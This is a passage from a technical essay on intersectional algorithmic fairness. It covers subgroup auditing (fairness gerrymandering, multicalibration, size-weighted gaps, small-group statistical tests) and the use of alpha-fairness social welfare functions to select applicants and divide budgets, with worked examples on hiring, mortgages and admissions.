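The law leaves much more room for using the criterion to make decisions. Local Law 144 doesn't prescribe how a tool should select people. Title VII even makes the main alternative harder to use, because Congress in 1991 barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Adding points for Black women breaks that rule, but giving more weight to applicants with low incomes, whatever their race or sex, does not. So an employer can leave the labels out of the selection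 but will still need them afterwards to count who was selected.

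## Auditing every combination of attributes

New York City's auditors combine only sex with race and ethnicity. Computer scientists have proposed checking every subgroup that an auditor can describe with a given set of attributes. This approach is the main alternative to a population-wide criterion. It still compares groups, but nobody has to guess in advance which combinations will matter.

### Fairness gerrymandering

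Kearns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population divided equally into Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier selects all the Black men and all the white women, and nobody else.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds exact parity on both, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper calls this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the researchers found similar patterns when they applied standard machine learning to real data.

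Checking four combinations is easy, but the number grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Many of these groups will have few or no members, and there may be too many groups to check one at a time.

### A limit that depends on group size

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population, *p*. A classifier passes if, for every subgroup in the chosen class,

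$$p\times\left|\,\text{selection rate of the subgroup}-\text{overall selection rate}\,\right|\le\gamma,$$

where γ is a tolerance that the designer sets. The left side is the number of selections the subgroup has gained or lost compared with the overall rate, as a share of the whole population. In the earlier hiring example with 1,000 applicants, 50 were Black women and the tool selected 15 of them. At the overall rate of 49% it would have selected 24.5, so the shortfall is 9.5 people, or 0.0095 of all applicants.

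The rule limits how far a group's selection rate can differ from the overall rate, but the limit loosens as the group gets smaller. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can differ by 2 percentage points, while a group that makes up 5% can differ by 20. Small groups have a looser limit because their rates are too noisy for a tight one. A second version of the rule compares selection rates only among the unqualified, and *p* then counts only the group's unqualified members.

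### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

To apply the rule, an auditor has to find the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially as hard as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone, a familiar problem in machine learning. If a simple rule predicts those decisions better than guessing, it also picks out a subgroup that the classifier treats differently. In the two-by-two example, the rule "only Black men are selected" gets 75% of the decisions right, against 50% for guessing.

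Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a badly treated subgroup, even when subgroups are defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary machine learning often does well in practice, but it may still miss one.

The same search can help train a fairer classifier. The paper sets up a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor. The Learner produces a classifier that makes few errors, and the Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. If that gap exceeds γ, the Learner receives a penalty that makes selecting members of that subgroup more or less favorable in the next round. The algorithms repeat this for thousands of rounds, each responding to the average of the other's earlier moves. The result is a series of classifiers, from which the user draws one at random for each decision. The limit γ therefore applies to people's chances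 of selection.

The researchers tested this on records of 1,994 American communities by predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. They chose 18 protected attributes related to race, such as the share of residents from each racial group and the racial makeup of the police. Predicting "low crime" for every community would be wrong 30% of the time. The best classifiers ranged from an error of about 12%, with a weighted gap of 0.025, to an error of about 21%, with no gap that the search could find. These figures come from the training data, so results for new communities could be worse.

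A weighted gap of 0.025 is also less strict than it looks. If a subgroup's low-crime communities make up 10% of the data, the share of them wrongly labelled high-crime can differ from the average by 25 percentage points. The rule also doesn't guarantee any group a minimum standard, because a classifier that rejects everyone has no gaps.

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) replace the approximate search with an exact one. Given enough time, the exact search always finds the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, but it may be very slow on large problems. During training, they add a constraint only when the search finds a subgroup over the limit, and fewer than ten constraints were often enough.

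Němeček and colleagues also prefer a narrower class of subgroups. They mostly use plain combinations of attributes, such as white women over 60, because these are easier to understand and act on. Kearns and colleagues instead define a subgroup by a weighted score on the protected attributes, which can combine parts of several groups.

### Multicalibration

Many systems predict a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay, and leave the decision to someone else. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed a similar check for these predictions. A predictor is calibrated for a group if about 30% of the members given a 30% chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other predicted probability. It is *multicalibrated* if this holds, within a set tolerance, for every subgroup above a minimum size in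 a chosen class.

The mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues shows why calibration for a few large groups is too weak. Of the 2,000 young applicants, 200 would repay. A bank could give each of them a predicted repayment probability of 10% and be perfectly calibrated for the young. But if 400 of them have permanent jobs and 140 of those 400 would repay, the true rate for that subgroup is 35%, not the 10% the bank predicted. If "young with a permanent job" is in the class, multicalibration requires the bank to correct this.

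The training method makes such corrections repeatedly. It looks for a subgroup, and a predicted value within it, where the actual rate differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance, then moves those people's predictions towards the actual rate. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process eventually stops. This is why Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see little conflict between multicalibration and accuracy. They proved that a multicalibrated predictor can match any given predictor's mean squared error to within six times the tolerance.

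But multicalibration doesn't bring groups' average outcomes closer together. In the mortgage example, the average prediction would still be 10% for young applicants and 33% for experienced ones, because those are the true rates. The paper defends this with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts the risk shouldn't lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's, but it also shouldn't rely on ancestry alone.

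Of the three parity measures, predictive rate parity comes closest to being met, because people with the same score have the same chance of repaying in every subgroup in the class. It may still fail when a bank accepts everyone above a cut-off, since one group may have more members far above it.

The subgroups don't have to involve protected attributes. A designer could choose all combinations of four features in the data and so protect many groups without naming any. However, this covers an ethnic minority only if the data contain ethnicity or features that closely track it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also say that their method doesn't address unfair data. If Amsterdam's investigators had been too quick to find fault with some applicants, a multicalibrated model would have learned to predict those judgements accurately.

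### Choosing the attributes and counting the groups

Both methods still require someone to choose the attributes and decide which combinations count. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue for protecting other attributes in their crime data, such as those related to gender. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, object that there is no clear point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. They also warn that a thousand or more constraints could leave no classifier that satisfies them all. A classifier that rejects everyone usually would, so the more realistic danger is that only nearly useless classifiers satisfy them.

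Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, counted how many groups a European auditor might face. They started with three yes-or-no attributes: being non-white, being cisgender and having a same-sex orientation. They then added three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities:

$$2\times2\times2\times3\times9\times12=2{,}592.$$

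This count leaves out age and probably understates the number of ethnic groups and nationalities. It also includes only groups defined by all six attributes. If an auditor can leave any attribute open, as in "Turkish women", the total rises to 14,039. Amsterdam's pilot had nearly 1,600 applications, so more than a third of the 2,592 groups would have been empty even if every applicant belonged to a different group.

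### Small groups under the size-weighted rule

Himmelreich and colleagues mainly object that the size-weighted rule gives the least protection to the groups that may need it most. The gap between two rates can't exceed 1, so *p* times the gap can't exceed *p*. If *p* is below γ, the group passes however badly the classifier treats it. With γ = 0.01 in a city of a million people, a classifier could reject all 9,000 members of a minority, select everyone else and still pass.

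The audit leaves larger groups unprotected when selection is less common. If the overall rate is 30%, no group can fall more than 30 points below it, so a classifier could reject everyone in any group of up to 3.3% of the population and still pass. The Black women in the hiring example are 5% of the applicants, and their size-weighted gap of 0.0095 is just under the limit.

Noise in the data justifies some allowance for small groups, but less than the rule gives them. The sampling error of a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so a group 100 times smaller has an error about 10 times larger, yet the rule allows it a gap 100 times larger. How reliably an auditor can estimate a group's rate also depends on the number of people in the group, not on its share *p*. One percent of a million people is 10,000, which is enough for a reliable estimate. A designer with that much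 data could set a lower γ, but this would also tighten the limit for large groups.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three conditions for a good measure of intersectional fairness. The first, "minimal justice", requires that the standard not be lower for some groups than for others, especially those with a history of discrimination. The size-weighted rule fails this condition. The second, "consistent conceptualization", requires a measure to apply one idea of fairness throughout. They argue that a different proposal fails this second condition because it aims at equality but lets a small number of people face severe discrimination.

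The third condition, "incentive compatibility", requires that nobody can improve their score by avoiding data or by making predictions they know to be wrong. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, which passes at γ = 0.01. If the developer collects more data until the group is 20% of the total, and the accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the model fails, although it would have passed without the extra data.

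### Two measures based on statistical tests

As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues suggest a minimum level of performance for every group, with an allowance for uncertainty. For a group of *n* people and a measured accuracy of *m*, they calculate

$$m\pm1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and uses the upper end of this range. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise, and uses the lower end. In each case, the model's score is the lowest value for any group. If a model is 80% accurate for a group of 25 people, the range is 67% to 93%, compared with 79% to 81% for a group of 2,500.

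This guarantees every group the same minimum accuracy, but a correct rejection counts as a success. An auditor could use another measure instead, such as the selection rate among the qualified.

The optimist's score may still discourage data collection. If a model is 50% accurate for a group, the upper end is 76% with 10 people but only 53% with 1,000. The researchers tested for this effect on 18 public datasets common in fairness research. In each one, they found the subgroup that determined the score and retrained the model with 10% of that subgroup's records, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Both scores tended to rise as they added data, so the incentive to collect less did not appear. However, they measured accuracy partly on records used to train the models, which may have contributed to the rise.

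They also tested the size-weighted gap on subgroups that made up no more than 10% of the data. As they added records, the gap grew for all of these subgroups in two of the four datasets they discuss in detail, and for nearly all of them, at least at first, in the other two. A developer who wanted a good result under this rule would therefore have a reason to leave those records out.

The alternative has its own problems with the smallest groups. In one dataset, a subgroup with a single member had a pessimistic score of −0.11, which is impossible for an accuracy. The formula also gives a range of zero width when every prediction for a group is correct, so one correct prediction would count as proof of perfect accuracy.

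Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model performed exactly at the required level for all 2,592 groups, about 130 would fail the optimist's test by chance. A standard correction for this raises the multiplier from 1.64 to about 4.1, which makes every range 2.5 times as wide. Himmelreich and colleagues mention this correction but present their measures only as illustrations.

### What an auditor can learn from a small group

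Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use different tests for large and small groups. For large groups, they use a formula similar to the one above. For small groups, they use a Bayesian method that starts with a broad range of possible rates and narrows it as data come in, which avoids impossible results such as a negative accuracy. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that a fixed threshold causes false alarms in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones.

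Even a good test can't detect much in a very small group. If an employer rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the disparity is statistically significant. If the employer rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The employer could reject everyone in a smaller group without the test detecting it, because even 34 rejections out of 34 are not unusual enough at that rate. The woman who sued the helicopter maker had a similar difficulty.

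A social welfare function partly avoids this problem because it counts a member of a rare group as much as anyone else. Some other criteria that don't use group labels also protect small groups less. Even with a social welfare function, checking whether a rare group ended up near parity still requires estimating its rate from the same few people.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) brings this kind of test into training. Its measure counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If the estimated gap is 12 points and the plausible range is 3 to 21, it counts as 3 points. If the range is −2 to 26, it counts as zero. The aim is to avoid losing accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise. In tests with many small groups, the training method based on this idea balanced fairness and accuracy better than the methods it was compared with.

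But zero can mean either that the model treats the group like everyone else or that the group is too small to tell. A small group that does suffer discrimination may get little protection in training, much as under the size-weighted rule, but here more data on the group can fix the problem. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) adds that most methods of this kind measure the uncertainty but don't determine whether to correct the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

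### Incomplete demographic data

Missing labels make small groups even smaller. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied the effect of missing labels using American census survey data. An automated audit compared several ways of correcting a model and recommended one. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases when Tomar hid race and sex labels from the correction methods, but in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with different random settings and samples.

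So the missing labels mattered less than the audit's ordinary instability. They could still do harm, because Tomar measured the gaps with the full labels, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Tomar also looked for a form of fairness gerrymandering. Among corrections that narrowed a gap by race or by sex, 69.9% widened a gap between combinations of the two or lowered accuracy for the worst-off combination, though reruns of the uncorrected model produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Almost all of the difference came from one method, which sets separate cut-offs for each group to reach the strict version of equalized odds. It cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for both the population and the worst-off combination, so Tomar classes it as levelling down.

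He recommends that auditors publish a rerun figure next to each rate, and state which subgroup is worst off and how often that changes. In his own reruns with complete labels, which excluded groups with fewer than 25 records, the worst-off combination changed 58.4% of the time.

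## Selecting people by alpha fairness: the model that raised the question

In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) start from individuals, whereas an auditor compares groups even when checking thousands of combinations. They work out whom a planner would select to maximize social welfare, then examine how the selection turns out for groups. They use alpha fairness because economists and engineers have defended it for about 70 years, and they aim to explore its consequences rather than defend it again.

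### Ranking people by the welfare gained

Suppose a planner has *m* places, such as mortgages or job interviews, and more than *m* applicants. Each applicant has a base utility *u* if rejected, and selection adds a benefit *a* to it. Both are expected values, so the benefit of a mortgage accounts for the chance of default and can be negative.

Alpha fairness adds up a separate term for each person. Selecting someone changes only that person's term, so the welfare gained is

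$$\Delta(\alpha)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(u+a)^{1-\alpha}-u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{for } \alpha\neq 1,\\[2ex] \log(u+a)-\log u & \text{for } \alpha=1.\end{cases}$$

This gain doesn't depend on who else is selected, so total welfare is a fixed amount (the welfare if the planner selected nobody) plus the gains of the people selected. The paper's first theorem is that the planner therefore maximizes total welfare by ranking everyone by Δ and taking the top *m*.

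An invented example with four applicants shows how the ranking changes with α.

| Applicant | Base utility | Benefit | Gain at α = 0 | Gain at α = 1 | Gain at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 4 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| In the middle | 2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Poor | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Poor, and harmed by selection | 1 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

If there is only one place, it goes to the well-off applicant at α = 0, to the one in the middle at α = 1 and to the poor one at α = 2. The last applicant's benefit is negative, so the gain Δ from selecting that person is negative at every α, because Δ always has the same sign as the benefit. The planner would select that person only if there were more places to fill than people who would benefit.

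No step in this procedure uses a group label. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whose gain is above the cut-off (leaving aside ties, which the rule doesn't settle). Nothing in the rule makes this share equal across groups.

### Two groups and three scenarios

To see when it does happen, Chen and colleagues divide the population into one protected group and everyone else. All members of the protected group have the same base utility, and everyone else has a higher one. Within each group, benefits are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. The paper's later figures for qualifications imply that the protected group is a third of the population.

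The paper has three scenarios, which differ only in the benefits.

| Scenario | What it represents | Benefits in the protected group | Benefits for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Protected applicants are less likely to be hired after an interview because their qualifications are less obvious | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Admissions | Some talented but disadvantaged students gain more from university than anyone else | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
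| Mortgages | A third of the protected group would be worse off with a loan, because they could default and face eviction | −0.5 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

Within a group, everyone has the same base utility, so the planner selects the people with the largest benefits first. Suppose the planner selects 60% of each group in the interview scenario. The last person selected from the protected group then has a benefit of 0.52, and the last person selected from outside it has a benefit of 0.9. If those two people's welfare gains differ, the planner can increase welfare by moving a place from one group to the other. So demographic parity maximizes welfare only at a value of α that makes the two gains equal.

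### When the model gives demographic parity

In the interview scenario, with 60% of the population selected, that value is α = 0.833. A smaller α gives the protected group a lower selection rate than everyone else, and a larger α gives it a higher one.

With base utilities of 1 for the protected group and 2 for everyone else, parity occurs at about 0.82, which is close to this figure. This example also shows roughly how quickly the rates change.

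| α | Selection rate, protected group | Selection rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 75% |
| 0.82 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 98% | 41% |

A bounded gap is much easier to achieve than exact parity. With these base utilities, any α between about 0.6 and 1.07 keeps the lower selection rate to at least four fifths of the higher one. But at α = 2, the planner selects nearly all of the protected group and well under half of everyone else.

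Chen and colleagues find that parity usually requires an α below 1. Proportional fairness (α = 1), the best-supported version of alpha fairness in theory and practice, usually selects protected people at a higher rate than everyone else. They conclude that demographic parity reflects a rather modest concern for fairness when utilities are considered.

Parity requires a smaller α in the admissions scenario than in the interview scenario, because the plain sum of utilities already counts the loss to a talented disadvantaged student who is rejected, which can be large. With the same base utilities of 1 and 2, and 60% selected, parity requires an α of only about 0.3 for admissions.

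If the university admits a quarter of its applicants, no α gives parity. Maximizing the plain sum already admits 33% of the protected group and 21% of everyone else, and raising α widens the gap. Parity is also impossible at any other admission rate below 40%. If the university admitted both groups at equal rates, the last protected student admitted would have a larger benefit and a lower base utility than the last student admitted from outside the group, so the protected student's gain would be larger at every α.

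The mortgage scenario has the opposite problem. Parity at an overall rate of 80% would mean giving loans to 80% of the protected group, but only two thirds of the group would benefit from one. No value of α supports this when the loans could go to other applicants who would benefit. As α increases, the protected group's rate approaches 67% and everyone else's approaches 87%. The ratio of these rates is 0.77, so they fail the four-fifths rule even with the strongest concern for the worst off.

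This seems more like a weakness of demographic parity than of alpha fairness, at least if the estimates of harm are right. To reach parity, the bank would have to lend to another 13% of the protected group, all of whom would be worse off. The result also depends heavily on how much harm an eviction is assumed to do. If a successful loan is valued at 1 and a default at −2, an applicant benefits on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. That threshold falls to one half if a default is valued at −1.

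### Equalized odds and predictive rate parity

For the other two measures, Chen and colleagues assume that 50% of the protected group and 65% of everyone else are qualified, which makes 60% of the whole population qualified. They also assume that qualified people benefit more than unqualified people in the same group, so the planner selects all of a group's qualified members before any of its unqualified ones. The measures' requirements then depend mostly on how many places there are.

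| Share of the population selected | Equalized odds | Predictive rate parity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Requires selecting about 21% of the protected group and 27% of everyone else | Almost always holds, because nearly everyone selected is qualified |
| 60% | Requires selecting exactly the qualified people in both groups | Requires the same selection |
| 80% | Almost always holds, because the planner selects nearly all the qualified people | Requires selecting about 67% of the protected group and 87% of everyone else |

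When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, both measures require only accurate selection. Equalized odds is more useful when places are scarce. It then generally needs a smaller α than demographic parity, so Chen and colleagues consider it less demanding. This may be why people find it easier to defend, as a form of equal opportunity, than a rule that compensates for past discrimination.

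They think predictive rate parity is rarely useful, because it is a real constraint only when the planner selects more people than are qualified. Parole might be an exception. If paroled members of a protected group reoffend less than other parolees, the parole board may have held them to a stricter standard. A larger α would relax that standard and release more of the group, which would lower the share of its parolees who are qualified.

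These conclusions depend on the planner never selecting an unqualified person ahead of a qualified one from the same group. Real lenders and parole boards can't avoid such mistakes. In the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, the bank rejected hundreds of people who would have repaid and lent to hundreds who would not. The dispute over COMPAS was about errors of this kind, which the model leaves out. Its case against predictive rate parity is therefore weaker when predictions are poor, since some of the people selected will be unqualified even when places are scarce.

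The model also simplifies by using even distributions of benefits. According to the paper, uneven distributions would be more realistic but would give basically the same qualitative results. The model counts only the applicants' utilities, so it leaves out a bank's losses on bad loans. It also leaves out the effect on an applicant's family, unless someone includes that in the applicant's own utility.

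### Whether one α can serve several groups

Later in 2024, Hooker made a stronger claim in a position paper for a workshop on logic programming. He wrote that a suitable α can yield "a desired degree of parity simultaneously across multiple groups" (in the proceedings, *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu, 2024). He cited only his paper with Chen and Leben for this, but that paper models just one protected group and leaves the wider question open.

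Exact parity between two groups gives one equation, which the planner can solve by adjusting α if a solution exists. A third group adds a second equation, but there is still only one α to adjust.

Suppose a planner has selected the same share of each of three groups, A, B and C. The last person selected from each group has the following benefit and base utility.

| Group | Benefit | Base utility | Gain at α = 0 | Gain at α = 0.38 | Gain at α = 1 |
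|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Parity between A and B requires α = 1, where both gains equal log 1.5 because selection raises utility by half in both groups. Parity between A and C requires an α of about 0.38. B and C have the same benefit but different base utilities, so parity between them requires α = 0. Each pair needs a different α, so no single value gives all three groups the same selection rate.

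So the claim is false if it means exact parity for any set of groups. It is more plausible if "a desired degree of parity" means a bounded gap. The size of that gap depends on how much people differ within each group.

Suppose the three groups are the same size and the planner selects half of all applicants. Benefits in each group are spread evenly within 0.5 of the group's figure in the table. At α = 0.38, the selection rates are 55% for A, 41% for B and 54% for C. At α = 1, they are 37%, 40% and 73%. No α raises the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest above about 0.76, so none satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the range of benefits were twice as wide, α = 0.38 would give rates of 52%, 46% and 52%, which easily satisfy the rule.

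Setting α = 1 also gives exact parity to any number of groups in one special case. At α = 1, the planner ranks people by *a*/*u*, the proportion by which selection would raise their utility. If this proportion has the same distribution in every group, the same share of each group will be above the cut-off, however poor or rich the group is. Some benefits could roughly meet this condition, but a planner would have to check it group by group.

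Later research on several groups has gone back to using group labels in the rule. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, apply alpha fairness to any number of groups, but they fix the groups in advance and allocate a resource instead of selecting people. They don't show that a single α brings the groups to parity.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) does prove a parity result for several groups. The result concerns the share of each group's members who are both qualified and selected. Under a condition on the data, the rule that makes the lowest share as high as possible also makes all the shares equal. The proof is by contradiction. If some group had a higher share than the lowest, the planner could raise the lowest share by selecting fewer people from that group and more from the groups at the bottom, so the original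 rule would not be the best one. The condition ensures that there is still room to select more people from the groups at the bottom.

This gives exact parity for any number of groups, but the designer has to name them. It also prioritizes the worst-off *group*, whereas alpha fairness with a very large α prioritizes the worst-off *individuals*, who may be spread unevenly across the groups.

### The problem of measuring utilities

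To use the selection rule, a planner needs a base utility and a benefit for every applicant. Changing the unit of measurement multiplies all utilities by the same number, which doesn't affect the ranking, but moving the zero point of the scale can change it.

If some utilities are zero or negative, Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's to make them all positive. But this can change who gets a place. At α = 1, the person from group C in the table above ranks ahead of the person from group A, because selection would raise C's utility by 80% and A's by 50%. If the planner adds 4 to everyone's utility, the increases become 16% for C and about 17% for A, so A ranks ahead.

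The paper's main finding about demographic parity also depends on where the zero of utility is set. With base utilities of 1 and 2, the interview scenario reached parity at an α of about 0.82. Adding 3 to both base utilities raises that α to about 2.2. Proportional fairness then selects 43% of the protected group and 68% of everyone else, whereas before it had favoured the protected group. So whether parity is a "modest" degree of fairness depends partly on the choice of zero, which a planner has to settle before choosing α sensibly.

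Benefits are also hard to estimate, because they depend on what would happen to the same person with and without a place. A model has to predict them from past data, and Wang and Chen point out that if the data reflect bias against a disadvantaged group, the model may underestimate that group's benefits. In the interview scenario at α = 1, again with base utilities of 1 and 2, the planner selects 67% of the protected group and 57% of everyone else. If the model underestimates every protected applicant's benefit by a quarter, the rates become 53% and 64%. The same criterion now favors everyone else, and nobody would notice without comparing the groups.

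Chen and colleagues simplify the analysis by giving everyone in a group the same base utility. But a planner who did this in practice would need to know each applicant's group, and would end up with a different cut-off for each group. In the interview scenario at α = 1, a protected applicant would need a benefit of at least 0.47, while anyone else would need at least 0.93.

That resembles the usual method of enforcing parity. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports earlier proofs that when a decision maker must equalize selection rates, either overall or among the qualified, the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group. Title VII bars American employers from setting different test score cutoffs by race or sex.

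The rule avoids group labels only if the planner measures each person's base utility individually, perhaps from income and savings. A poor applicant from outside the protected group then gets the same extra weight as an equally poor applicant inside it, and a rich member of the protected group gets none. This is arguably fairer, but it no longer counts any disadvantage that the financial data don't capture, such as discrimination by other employers.

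Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. They used machine learning to predict which households were most deprived and which would gain the most from the money. High deprivation corresponds roughly to a low base utility, and a large gain to a large benefit, so a planner who looks only at deprivation acts as if α were very large. They found that targeting only by deprivation was not attractive by standard measures of social welfare unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive.

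So both can be measured, at least for a single programme with good data on outcomes. But conclusions about whom to help may depend on the prediction method. In an earlier version of the study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) showed that a planner who used simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions.

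## Dividing a budget by alpha fairness, with and without group labels

Chen and colleagues found demographic parity only under particular conditions, partly because an applicant either gets a mortgage or doesn't. By contrast, a planner can give everyone some money, medicine or hours of care. For goods like these, alpha fairness limits the gaps between all subgroups without anyone having to name them.

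### The best way to split a budget

Suppose a planner has a fixed budget to spend on a population. Giving a person one unit of a resource costs *c* and adds *r* to their utility, where *c* and *r* can differ from person to person. Someone who receives *d* units has a utility of *u* = *rd*. A person's *return*, *r*/*c*, is the utility they gain per unit of money spent on them.

Spending slightly more on someone raises their utility at the rate *r*/*c*, and alpha fairness weights small gains by $u^{-\alpha}$. So the welfare gained per unit of money is $(r/c)\,u^{-\alpha}$. In the best division this number is the same for everyone, because otherwise the planner could raise welfare by moving money from a person with a lower number to a person with a higher one. Solving for *u* gives

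$$u=k\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where *k* depends on the budget and is the same for everyone. Wang and Chen derive this solution formally in an appendix.

The money spent on each person is proportional to $(r/c)^{1/\alpha-1}$. At α = 1 the exponent is zero, so everyone gets the same amount, whatever their return. When α is below 1, people with high returns get more. When it is above 1, people with low returns get more, to make up for how little each unit does for them.

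### A limit that covers every subgroup

Everyone's utility lies between *k* times the smallest value of $(r/c)^{1/\alpha}$ and *k* times the largest. A group's average has to lie in the same range. For any two groups A and B, therefore,

$$\frac{\text{average utility of A}}{\text{average utility of B}}\le\left(\frac{\text{largest } r/c}{\text{smallest } r/c}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The table shows this limit when the largest return is four times the smallest. The last three columns give an example in which half the people have a return of 4, half have a return of 1, and the budget is 1 per person.

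| α | Limit on the ratio | Utility with a return of 4 | Utility with a return of 1 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

(At α = 0 the planner doesn't care how the high-return people share the money, and the table assumes they share it equally.)

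The same bound on the gap applies to every subgroup, including tiny minorities and single people, whereas the size-weighted rule of Kearns and colleagues gets looser as groups get smaller. In this example, the planner would need an α of about 6.2 or more to satisfy the four-fifths rule for every possible pair of groups.

Two groups reach the limit only if everyone in one has the highest return and everyone in the other has the lowest. The groups people care about are usually more mixed. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have the return of 4, the ratio of their averages is 1.27 at α = 1 and 1.14 at α = 2, well below the limits of 4 and 2.

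Exact parity for every subgroup is also possible, in average money received at α = 1 or in average utility as α goes to infinity. These two kinds of parity conflict whenever returns differ. In the example, equalizing utility gives 80% of the money to the half of the population with low returns. An auditor who compared spending per head would then see a large gap, in the opposite direction from the gap in utility at α = 1.

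### Two conditions that the limit needs

The derivation assumes that people start with nothing. Suppose two people have the same return, but one already has a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 1, and the budget can add 4 in total. At any α above 0, the planner gives it all to the poorer person, who ends up with 5. Because their returns are equal, the formula would limit the ratio of their utilities to 1, but the richer person still has twice as much. If the planner ignores what people already have, the limit holds for what they gain from this budget but doesn't cover the inequality they started with.

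It also assumes that nobody's share is capped. For example, two people might have returns of 4 and 1 from a medicine, with neither able to use more than one dose. If the budget covers both doses, each person gets one, and the ratio of their utilities is 4 at every α. Raising α gives more weight to the worse-off person but can't help them, because they already have all the medicine they can use.

### The cost in total utility

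In the table, average utility falls from 4.00 at α = 0 to 2.50 at α = 1, a loss of 38%. The loss reaches 50% at α = 2 and 58% at α = 10, so most of it occurs by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 10 lowers average utility by a third and raises the utility of the low-return people from 1.00 to 1.55.

When returns differ by a factor of four, the loss can't exceed 75%, because even the least productive spending yields a quarter of what the most productive would. But this ceiling rises quickly if a few people gain very little from the resource. Suppose 99 people have a return of 1 and one person has a return of 0.01. That person gets 1% of the money at α = 1, 9% at α = 2, and just over half with infinite α. In the last case, everyone else's utility is roughly half what it would be under an equal split. This seems to me the strongest practical reason not to choose a very large α.

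Other allocation problems can cost more. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, calculated how much total utility alpha fairness can lose in the worst case, for a very wide class of problems in which everyone could reach the same maximum utility if the planner cared only about them. For *n* people, the share lost is at most

$$1-\min_{1\le x\le n}\frac{x^{1+1/\alpha}+n-x}{x^{1+1/\alpha}+(n-x)x}.$$

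| α | Largest possible loss, 10 people | Largest possible loss, 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 64% |
| 1 | 47% | 81% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% |
| Infinite | 67% | 96% |

Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples whose losses came within 0.5 percentage points of the formula's bound on average. In one type, people share a single budget, nobody's utility can exceed 1, and some people need much more of the resource than others to reach 1. When people's maximum utilities differ, the bound tends to get worse. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) later gave the exact worst case at α = 1 for any number of people, with equal or unequal maximums.

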